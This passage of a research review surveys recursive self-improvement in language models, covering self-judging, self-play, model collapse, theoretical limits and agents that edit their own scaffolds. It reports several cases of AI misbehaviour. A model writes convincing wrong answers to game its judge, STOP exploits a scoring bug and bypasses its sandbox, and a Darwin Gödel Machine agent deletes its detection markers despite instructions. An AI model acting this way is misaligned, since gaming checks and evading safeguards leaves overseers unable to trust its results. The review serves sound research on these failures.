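The formula for the gap helps explain this. At the start, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With 21% of answers right, filtering should have raised the share to about 28%, a gap of seven points. But the model could also raise its reward by writing wrong answers that looked better, and it did. After training, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, which reduced the gap to about one point, and the model was no more accurate. When Zhou rewarded true matches instead, accuracy increased by three points and the judge's acceptance of wrong answers did not rise.

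Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before, although the answers had been optimised against Qwen. Even a panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The new wrong answers were tidy but contained arithmetic errors, and they were not longer or showier than the old ones.

This is a worst case in one respect, because the judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. If a model is nearly always right, the overstatement must be small. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right and the overstatement fell to between 9 and 13 percentage points. But a self-improving system is supposed to move on to problems that it mostly gets wrong, where the overstatement can be large again.

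Zhou found a remedy for problems with a definite answer. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was merely told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72%. Using the stricter judge as the reward during training kept false acceptances at zero. However, this judge can approve only what it can work out for itself, so it loses the ability to recognise a good answer that it could not have produced. That ability was the reason for expecting a generation-verification gap.

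Another option is to train the judge as well. J-Zero, from Chu and colleagues, adds a Judge to a Challenger and a Solver. To avoid teaching the Judge its own mistakes, they train it on pairs of answers where they can guess which is better from how each was produced. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. An answer built from solved subtasks should be better than one written in a single go.

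These guesses are imperfect. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside referee, preferred the answer built from subtasks in only 21% of comparisons in the first round, but in more than half from the fourth round on. J-Zero still improved through all ten rounds that the researchers ran. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended writing and advice. R-Zero peaked at round two in the same tests. When J-Zero's Judge was frozen, the scores levelled off after about three rounds and ended at 52.7 and 16.4. Continuing to train the Judge therefore helped most on the open-ended tasks, where nothing else could check the answers.

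J-Zero ran for ten rounds, which is long for this literature, but its Judge began as an off-the-shelf reward model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preferences curated by people and AI systems. The Solver may have spent much of those ten rounds learning what that reward model already contained.

### Programs and proofs as verifiers

Code and formal mathematics avoid most of these difficulties because a computer can check an answer regardless of how convincing it looks. A model can also set its own problems in these fields without knowing the solutions.

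In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short Python programs with inputs, then ran the programs to get the outputs. This gave three kinds of exercise: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and reconstructing the program from examples. The model received a larger reward for proposing harder exercises, but none for exercises it always or never solved. It also received a reward for each correct answer, which was checked by running Python.

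Although people supplied none of the exercises, the model also improved on ordinary programming and mathematics tests. The average score of a version with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tests close to the training exercises, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

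Absolute Zero is also one of the few papers to measure how much the "improver" contributes. In a separate run on a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers trained the model only to solve exercises, and not to propose better ones, it still reached 45.4, so learning to propose better exercises accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points gained.

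Problem-setting matters more in longer runs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-weight model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They gave it a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. In each round:

1. A Solver tried to prove every theorem eight times.
2. For each theorem still unproved, a Conjecturer wrote an easier, related one, and the Solver tried that too.
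3. Lean checked the proofs, and the Solver trained on the correct ones, with a preference for hard problems.
4. The Conjecturer earned a reward for theorems that were hard but provable, multiplied by a score from a Guide, a frozen copy of the model that rated how relevant and clean each theorem was.

After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-weight model of the same family could prove in four attempts. This is one of the strongest results for self-play in language models, but the small model had made far more attempts, about 1,600 at each theorem, and its total includes every theorem it had proved in any round.

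The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is more informative. That method left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10% of those theorems within 8 million attempts and made steady progress from the start.

Bailey and colleagues tested the method with parts removed or frozen. When the Conjecturer had no Guide and did not see the unproved theorems, it wrote hard but useless problems, and the Solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. When they froze the Conjecturer, the Solver soon learned all it could from the Conjecturer's problems. When they removed only the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write long, contorted statements, more than 80% of them strings of alternatives joined by "or". Lean did not prevent this because it does not check whether a theorem is worth proving, only whether its proof is correct.

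The curve flattened all the same. Bailey and colleagues fitted it with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of theorems proved, R₀ the share at the start, C the number of attempts, C_mid the midpoint of the curve and B its steepness. A is the level at which it ends up, and their estimate for A was 67.1%, against 65.5% without the Guide. The formula has a ceiling built in, so the fit estimates where the ceiling lies and can't test whether there is one. Nor did the loop run on the model's resources alone. People chose the theorems and spent a long trial run refining the Guide's instructions, GPT-5 mini weeded out faulty theorems, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples to teach the Guide its output format.

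In theory, self-play in mathematics need not level off so soon. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network. If the network is well connected and training gives the prover certain guarantees, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the conjecturer moves through the network at random. This result concerns only the number of theorems, so many of them could be trivial. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to steer the conjecturer towards more fundamental statements.

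### Sharpening, and whether reinforcement learning adds ability

One explanation for the early gains and the later plateaus is sharpening, in which training makes the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes sharpening as moving the model towards outputs it already gave a high probability.

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's score on contest mathematics rose from 21.4% to 66.4% in only 30 training steps and was 65.2% at step 50. Over the first 30 steps, its average answer grew from about 3,500 to 15,900 tokens. Qwen3-14B came with a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which was switched off in the tests. The training may largely have restored the model's existing habit of reasoning at length.

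To test for sharpening, researchers give the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to 0.1%:

| Average over both problems | One attempt | 64 attempts |
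|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 53% |

The trained model looks nine times better when each model gets one attempt, but the original does better when each gets 64. Training has made one solution reliable but nearly eliminated the other.

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in 2025 for several families of models, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already produce, and narrows the set of problems the model can solve at all. *ProRL*, from the same year, found the opposite after much longer training on more varied tasks, with measures to stop the model from settling too early on a few solutions. The trained model did better than the original at every number of attempts, and solved some problems the original never solved.

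Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, presents both sides of this dispute and adds an experiment in which answers could be checked exactly. A model with 4 billion weights saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and had to write a small program that applied it to new text. Strozzi trained the model on its own correct programs, then repeated the process. On the easier tasks, the first round added 6.4 points and the second added 2.3. On harder tasks, which left more room for improvement, the rounds added 3.2 and 3.9. In all four independent runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the original when each had eight attempts per task, but fewer when each had 64.

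Strozzi also questions the evidence from problems that the original model "never" solves, because zero successes can just mean too few attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a more than one-in-four chance of failing 64 times in a row.

The two findings are compatible. A few rounds of copying correct answers can sharpen a model, while thousands of steps on varied tasks take it further. Strozzi suggests this, as does the theorem-proving run of Bailey and colleagues, in which self-play solved problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled on.

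The objection that training only sharpens abilities a model already has is also weaker than it seems, because sharpening can make new tasks practical. Suppose a research task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten billion tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. The model could already do each step occasionally, but its ability to do the whole task is new in practice. It can then try problems that it had almost no chance of solving before, and its successes become training data for the next round. Sharpening sets a limit only if a problem requires a step that the model would never get right by chance.

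### Whether later rounds profit from earlier ones

A better model could plausibly train itself more effectively. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher model is a running average of the student's weights, so it improves as the student does. A stronger teacher writes better problems, gives more accurate guidance and makes fewer mistakes when it checks the data. If these effects are large, a second round of training should improve the model more than extending the first round by the same amount.

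Schröder (2026) tested this directly in *The Frontier Must Grow*. Qwen3-4B wrote programs in the language Lua and predicted what each would print. If it was wrong at least once in four tries, Schröder added the program to a pool, along with the correct output from the Lua interpreter. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh adapter for the original model on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. Because the answers came from the interpreter, the model could learn from problems it never solved, which it couldn't do if it trained only on a filtered set of its own answers.

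On a new exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and finally 16.7%. Schröder also had the original model propose 2,100 such programs and trained on them all at once, which gave 14.6%. The remaining 2.1 points, which might come from having improved models choose the later programs, were too few to rule out chance. Most of the improvement came from having more checked data, whichever version of the model proposed it. The same loop produced no gain on tasks in real code repositories, or for an agent built on a 27-billion-weight model.

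Few researchers run this kind of control. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results of each run. Testing on unused tasks matters because a useless change can raise the score by luck. A loop that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far will keep about four by chance.

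A rising curve also can't show whether the improver has become better, because the model and the improver change together. An unchanged improver may produce larger gains if the model has reached a point where progress is easier, and a better improver may produce smaller gains as the score nears its maximum. Chen and colleagues therefore call for the test described earlier, which compares the old and new improvers like for like. Four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver had made that comparison.

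## Arguments that a closed loop must degrade

The plateaus in self-training could be engineering problems that better verifiers and harder tasks would solve. But some researchers argue that a closed loop, meaning a training loop that receives no new information from outside the model, has to get worse, or at least can't get better, however well people design it. A related argument is that a language model is bound to go wrong if it writes for long enough.

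### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes what happens when each generation of a model learns from text that the previous one generated. The models first lose the rare cases in the original data, and later converge on something with much less variety and little resemblance to the original. Three kinds of error add up: each training set is a finite sample, the network can't represent the data exactly, and training is imperfect. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse.

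The simplest example is a "model" that consists of a bell curve, with a mean and a variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). In each round, a program draws n samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The samples lie at an average squared distance of σ² from the old mean. But the new curve uses the samples' own mean, which is off by σ²/n in average squared distance, and the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the old one by exactly that amount. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore

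σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

and after k rounds it is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ times the original variance. With n = 100 and k = 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, so on average 37% of the variance is left.

Statisticians usually correct for this shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance. The correction keeps the expected variance constant, but the curve still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up, while in a typical run the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, even with the correction, the variance goes to zero with probability one.

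Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a word occurs once in a large body of text, and a program makes a new text of the same length by picking words at random from the original, with repeats allowed. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text. If it doesn't appear, later rounds can't bring it back, because each round draws only from the text before it.

Common words last much longer. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that a word occurring 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds, and that a bell curve refitted to n samples each round takes roughly n rounds to collapse. Since leading models train on trillions of tokens, sampling error alone would take a very long time to ruin them. Suresh and colleagues note that their models are close to toy models, and the other two kinds of error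 could make real models collapse faster.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, OPT-125m, which is tiny by today's standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a training set of the same size for the next generation, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real text and sometimes wrote things that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each new training set, the models degraded only slightly.

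Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even without the original data, the error in a 2023 version of the experiment rose, fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit or rare cases to disappear. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while another team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

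### Keeping old data and filtering new data

The proofs of collapse assume that each generation's data replace all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data. The researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The researchers either replaced the earlier data with this collection or combined the two, then trained the next model from scratch on the result.

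With replacement, the error on test stories rose round after round, and by the eighth round one model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set does not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic data still got worse, though more slowly. (The "real" data in this experiment were themselves stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

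Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with a simple linear model in which every round adds random error. With replacement, each round adds the same amount, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, round i adds only 1/i² as much as the first round, because the new data are a shrinking part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error stays bounded however long the loop runs.

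Keeping the original data bounds the model's error but provides no way to surpass those data. Accumulation also worked less well for an image generator trained on faces, whose error kept rising slowly and whose pictures lost details such as glasses.

Later theoretical work has mostly supported the reply, with conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, for a common method of fitting models, collapse is avoidable even as the share of real data goes to zero. The proof needs standard technical assumptions, and the paper also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similar result for bell curves in many dimensions. Any fixed share of real data is enough to avoid collapse, as is a share that shrinks slowly enough, but learning slows as the share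 falls.

Other results appear more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are insufficient. Part of the conflict is over what counts as collapse. Strong collapse means that adding more data eventually stops helping, so performance plateaus, whereas the older proofs concern models that keep getting worse. How much real data a large language model needs is still an open question.

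Filtering is the other common remedy. A verifier that rejects bad outputs adds information that the model's own samples lack, so the bell-curve calculation no longer applies. But a biased filter can itself cause collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies organisations that check synthetic data against their own small, biased collections. Their filters remove the variety that the next generation needs.

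Reinforcement learning can also fail after a good start. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model trained with a simple version of it quickly improved at writing code, then lost the ability to write it correctly, although the task had not changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, cites a system whose acceptance scores rose while its answers became less correct, much as in Zhou's experiment with a model that judged its own mathematics.

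If collapse were unavoidable, a system that trained only on its own outputs could not keep improving. Improvement of the improver, self-sustaining acceleration and runaway would also be impossible for such a system, since they all need gains to add up over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues make roughly this argument, treating collapse as a separate bottleneck from a model's poor judgement of its own changes. But the proofs cover loops that discard old data and accept every output, and a developer who wants a better model has no reason to build such a loop. Collapse is a real risk in self-training, especially for rare knowledge, but it is not inevitable.

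### Whether computation can create information

A more general objection is that a closed loop has nothing to learn from, because processing data can't add information to them. Information theory contains a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model is trained on data about the world, and a successor is trained only on that model's outputs, the successor can't have more mutual information with the world than the first model did. For the same reason, no software can recover a number plate from a photograph so blurred that several plates would have produced the same image.

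The algorithmic counterpart applies to single objects instead of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any program f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant, because "print x, then run f on it" is itself a program that produces the result. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a similar limit on information about something else: processing x can't raise what x reveals about a separate object by much more than the length of the processing program.

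Both theorems are correct, but AlphaZero seems to contradict them. This DeepMind program learned to play chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. By Kolmogorov's measure, its trained network therefore contains little information beyond that short description and the random numbers used in training, yet it plays better than any human.

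The explanation is that both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already settle the best move in every position, so by these measures AlphaZero has nothing to learn. An observer with limited computing power needs a great deal of computation to find those moves. Likewise, the axioms of mathematics determine which theorems follow, but finding the proofs still takes work. The small prover trained by Bailey and colleagues got better at finding proofs without receiving any new axioms.

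Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for observers with limited computing power. It measures how much structure a learner can extract from data with a given amount of computation, leaving out whatever looks random to that learner. Unlike the older measures, it can increase through computation alone. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules for switching cells on and off in a grid produce shapes that travel and collide in regular ways. Learning how these shapes behave can help an observer that doesn't have the computing power to simulate every cell. Finzi and colleagues add that epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

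The theorems do limit knowledge of facts that nothing inside the loop determines. A sealed model can't work out the result of a medical trial that nobody has run. Some questions in AI research are also of this kind, such as whether people will find a new model helpful. But whether one training method gives a lower prediction error than another on a given dataset follows from the code and the data, so a system with enough chips can compute the answer.

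The theorems support a limit on what a sealed system can know about the world. That limit could stop runaway improvement if the improvement depended on new facts about the world and the system could not make observations. The objection fails as a claim about ability, because it would rule out even one round of improvement in a closed loop, and AlphaZero is a counterexample.

### Zenil's limits paper

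The most ambitious attempt to turn these arguments into a proof is by Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in January. He describes the training data for each new model as a mixture:

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

P is the true distribution of the data, Qₜ is the distribution the current model produces, and αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. If α stays fixed and each model fits its training data perfectly, the gap between Qₜ and P is multiplied by 1 − α each round. An outside share of 10% would close 90% of the gap in 22 rounds. If αₜ falls towards zero, outside data corrects the model less and less, and small errors from sampling and training build up. Zenil argues that the model's outputs then become less varied and their average drifts randomly.

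Zenil's definition of outside signal includes human text, feedback from an environment, results from a simulator and outputs that an external verifier has checked. The result does not apply to systems that keep receiving such a signal, such as programs that learn a game under fixed rules. Zenil's conclusion about the singularity therefore also requires the premise that as a system depends less on people, its share of outside signal shrinks toward zero.

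That premise is the argument's weak point, because an AI that runs its own code, tests and laboratory experiments could do without people entirely and still receive constant corrections from outside. A vanishing share of real data doesn't guarantee collapse either. In the accumulation experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the original data make up only 1/t of the training set after t rounds. That share goes to zero, yet the error in their linear model stays bounded. Zenil's equation doesn't cover this case because it takes all the synthetic data from the latest model, whereas an accumulated set also contains the output of earlier models that had drifted less.

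In a later revision, Zenil makes much narrower claims. Zenil had originally promised a proof that collapse is inevitable as outside data run out, but now calls collapse "one possible outcome of finite recursive replacement" and accepts that a system could be "highly autonomous while continuously seeking external evidence". Zenil also disclaims the earlier claim that generative models can't produce truly new concepts, but still argues that generating one's own training data doesn't amount to improvement unless something independent tests the results. That thesis is hard to dispute, and most people who build self-training systems would agree with it.

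The revision also adds experiments. In one, a program had to identify a hidden rule from the first eight bits of a sequence. Over 14 cycles it either accepted its own prediction as the next piece of evidence or received a true bit from outside:

| Evidence added in each cycle | Accuracy on later bits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| A true bit, chosen at random | 99.0% | 87.5% |
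| A true bit, chosen where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

The closed loop stayed where it started and did not degrade. The other two loops received 14 pieces of the right answer, so the contrast with them is less surprising than it looks.

Another experiment fits the reply from AlphaZero better. Zenil fixed the evidence at 16 bits and had a program search through longer and longer candidate rules. The extra search improved its predictions of later bits without any new data, and the best method reached about 75% accuracy. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits reached 54%. The search had an advantage, because people had supplied a list of candidate rules that included the right one.

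The largest addition is a set of tests on 26 released model checkpoints from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. The tests address a different question, whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction based on every program that could have produced the data, with more weight given to shorter programs. Zenil had the models predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a standard statistical code that takes no account of how simple a rule is. A reference predictor built on Solomonoff's principle can never do more than 3.32 bits worse than that code in total. After 24 digits, every model had done worse than that on its hardest sequence, by 4.5 bits at best and 36.5 bits in the median case.

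None of the 26 models trained on its own output during the tests, so the results don't show whether a training loop degrades. Zenil also limits the results to models treated as digit predictors in one format. The results are evidence against the claim that current language models are already near-ideal predictors, but recursive self-improvement doesn't require them to be.

If the original argument were sound, it would refute its main target, runaway without people, and also repeated gain in any loop whose outside signal fades away. The revised argument refutes none of the five claims for a system that keeps testing its changes against something it doesn't control.

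### LeCun's compounding errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that language models can't be made reliable over long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005% of the time. A research project takes far more tokens, so by this argument a language model could never carry one out alone.

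The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and never repaired. In practice, most tokens are easy, such as the second half of a word, and a few carry most of the risk. A model can also detect a mistake and go back to correct it. Suppose it still makes an error once in a thousand tokens, but while its work contains an error, it has a 1% chance per token of fixing it. In the long run, its work is then correct about 91% of the time, and this share no longer falls as the output gets longer.

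Longer answers are often better. In the training run described earlier, Qwen3-14B's score on contest mathematics tripled while its answers grew more than fourfold. With a fixed error rate, the formula would have predicted a drop from 21% to about 0.1%. Training also changed the model, but perhaps mainly by making it reason at length, which gives it room to check its work.

Agents can also catch errors by running their code. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If every error ruined the result, this would require an implausibly low error rate per token.

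The argument still partly holds for mistakes that a model can't recognise. If an agent misunderstands the goal of an experiment, a thousand further steps may only build on the misunderstanding, and its own tests may share it. The chance of repairing such mistakes is close to zero, so LeCun's formula is roughly right for them if n counts important decisions instead of tokens.

If the argument were sound in general, it would refute runaway without people. It would also refute self-sustaining acceleration if that required long stretches of unsupervised research. It would not refute one round of gain or repeated gain, because a model can help to train its successor through many short tasks that people or programs check. The error rate e can also change from one generation to the next. When e is small, the length of task that a model can finish with a given chance of success is proportional to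 1/e, so a successor with half the error rate could handle tasks twice as long.

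## Rewriting the code around a fixed model

An agent can also improve while its weights stay the same, by rewriting its scaffold. This is the closest existing thing to Yudkowsky's seed AI. A scaffold is ordinary source code, and it can be short enough for the model to read in full. A change takes effect as soon as the program restarts, without a training run. But the agent still relies on the same model for its reasoning.

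### STOP: an improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this with GPT-4. They wrote a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself code, it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

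Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û is the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces for a set of test problems.

The main problem was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. Over five runs, average accuracy on new puzzles rose during the first three rounds, though not in every run. An improver from the fourth round also did better than the original on five other problems. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. GPT-4 had rewritten the improver to use search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the best solutions so far.

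With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop lowered average performance. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the damaged improver was then used to produce the next one.

STOP also exploited mistakes in its scoring. One solution achieved an "accuracy" of over 1,000% by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which the scoring code miscounted. GPT-4 apparently bypassed the sandbox, a restriction on running code, in 0.42% of 10,000 separate attempts to improve the original program. A written warning did not reduce the rate. Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because the model never changes.

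### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only its latest improver, so one bad round can spoil the rest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep an archive of agents instead. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but benchmark tests take the place of proofs. The archive starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a crude file editor. Each step then adds at most one new agent:

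1. A program draws a parent from the archive at random, giving some agents better odds than others.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it passes this first stage, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
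5. The archive keeps the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The odds of choosing an agent in step 1 are proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four working children. A new agent that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Good agents therefore get more chances, but the program keeps returning to neglected ones.

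Zhang and colleagues ran 80 steps on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the self-edits in both runs, while the smaller o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The researchers also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
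| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most because it kept agents that scored worse than their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

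In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so no agent used its improvements to make further ones. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so at most 11 points came from improving the agent that made the edits. The comparison also favours the full system, because one run of it took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-improvement cost about $10,000.

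Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain was not just luck. But some of it came from selecting agents that had scored well by chance. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the small set of tasks used to select it and 30.7% on the whole benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2%.

The self-edits were sensible and modest. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Others made it try a task several times, take account of its earlier attempts, and have a model pick the best solution. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent that people had designed, but not as well as the best closed-source agents.

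### How it gamed its own measure

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude. When its context got very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its record of real tool calls, so that if the markers appeared in Claude's own text, they would show it was imitating a call.

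One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it had not fixed the fault. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and without markers the detector found nothing. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool calls from the output.

The researchers had hidden the detector because gaming was more common when the agents could see it. But the detector relied on markers that the agents' code produced, and the agents could edit that code. In the main runs, o1 saw the official tests when it diagnosed failures, so it could have suggested hard-coding the answers. The researchers inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

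### Systems that edit the editing procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. That is plausible when both jobs are coding, but it isn't guaranteed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore chooses which agents to modify by estimating how well all their descendants perform. Its designers found that the descendants' performance can differ from the agent's own score. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, writes new tools for itself while working on a task.

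The assumption seems weaker outside coding, since an agent that learns to write better poetry has not learned to edit Python. In *Hyperagents*, an overlapping team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption by making the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that modifies the program. Because the second part can rewrite itself, the system can change how it looks for improvements, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for diagnosing failures were fixed.

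Hyperagents developed a persistent memory and a way to track performance across versions, neither of which the researchers had supplied. On Polyglot they gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they did better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The researchers then moved hyperagents from those two tasks to grading Olympiad mathematics, where they were still good at producing improved agents. Nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes modifications. This transfer is some of the best evidence that a system can learn a general skill of improving agents. But the models, tasks and tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

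The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets its evaluators evolve and checks each new one against fixed references, but this is still risky. Chen and colleagues report that the system's evolved theorem prover outscored a human-designed one only when the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08.

### Recursa

In November 2026, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, applied a similar loop to legal work, where no program can check most answers. Their system, built at Alibaba, edits only text: its instructions, a set of written procedures called skills, and a memory of what it has tried. It first reads the documents of the new field, summarises them, and practises on tasks that it writes itself. It then works through training tasks with feedback:

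1. Copies of the model attempt the tasks in parallel.
2. A learner, which runs on the same model, reads the failed attempts and looks for the cause.
3. The learner edits the instructions and skills.
4. The model repeats the affected tasks along with a sample of those it had passed, and the learner keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones.

A learner can split larger jobs among other learners and merge their edits. It also records which strategies worked, so the search for improvements can change in later rounds.

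The share of unseen test tasks whose answers passed every check rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. These gains came without help from a stronger model, but people still had to provide the training tasks and a source of feedback.

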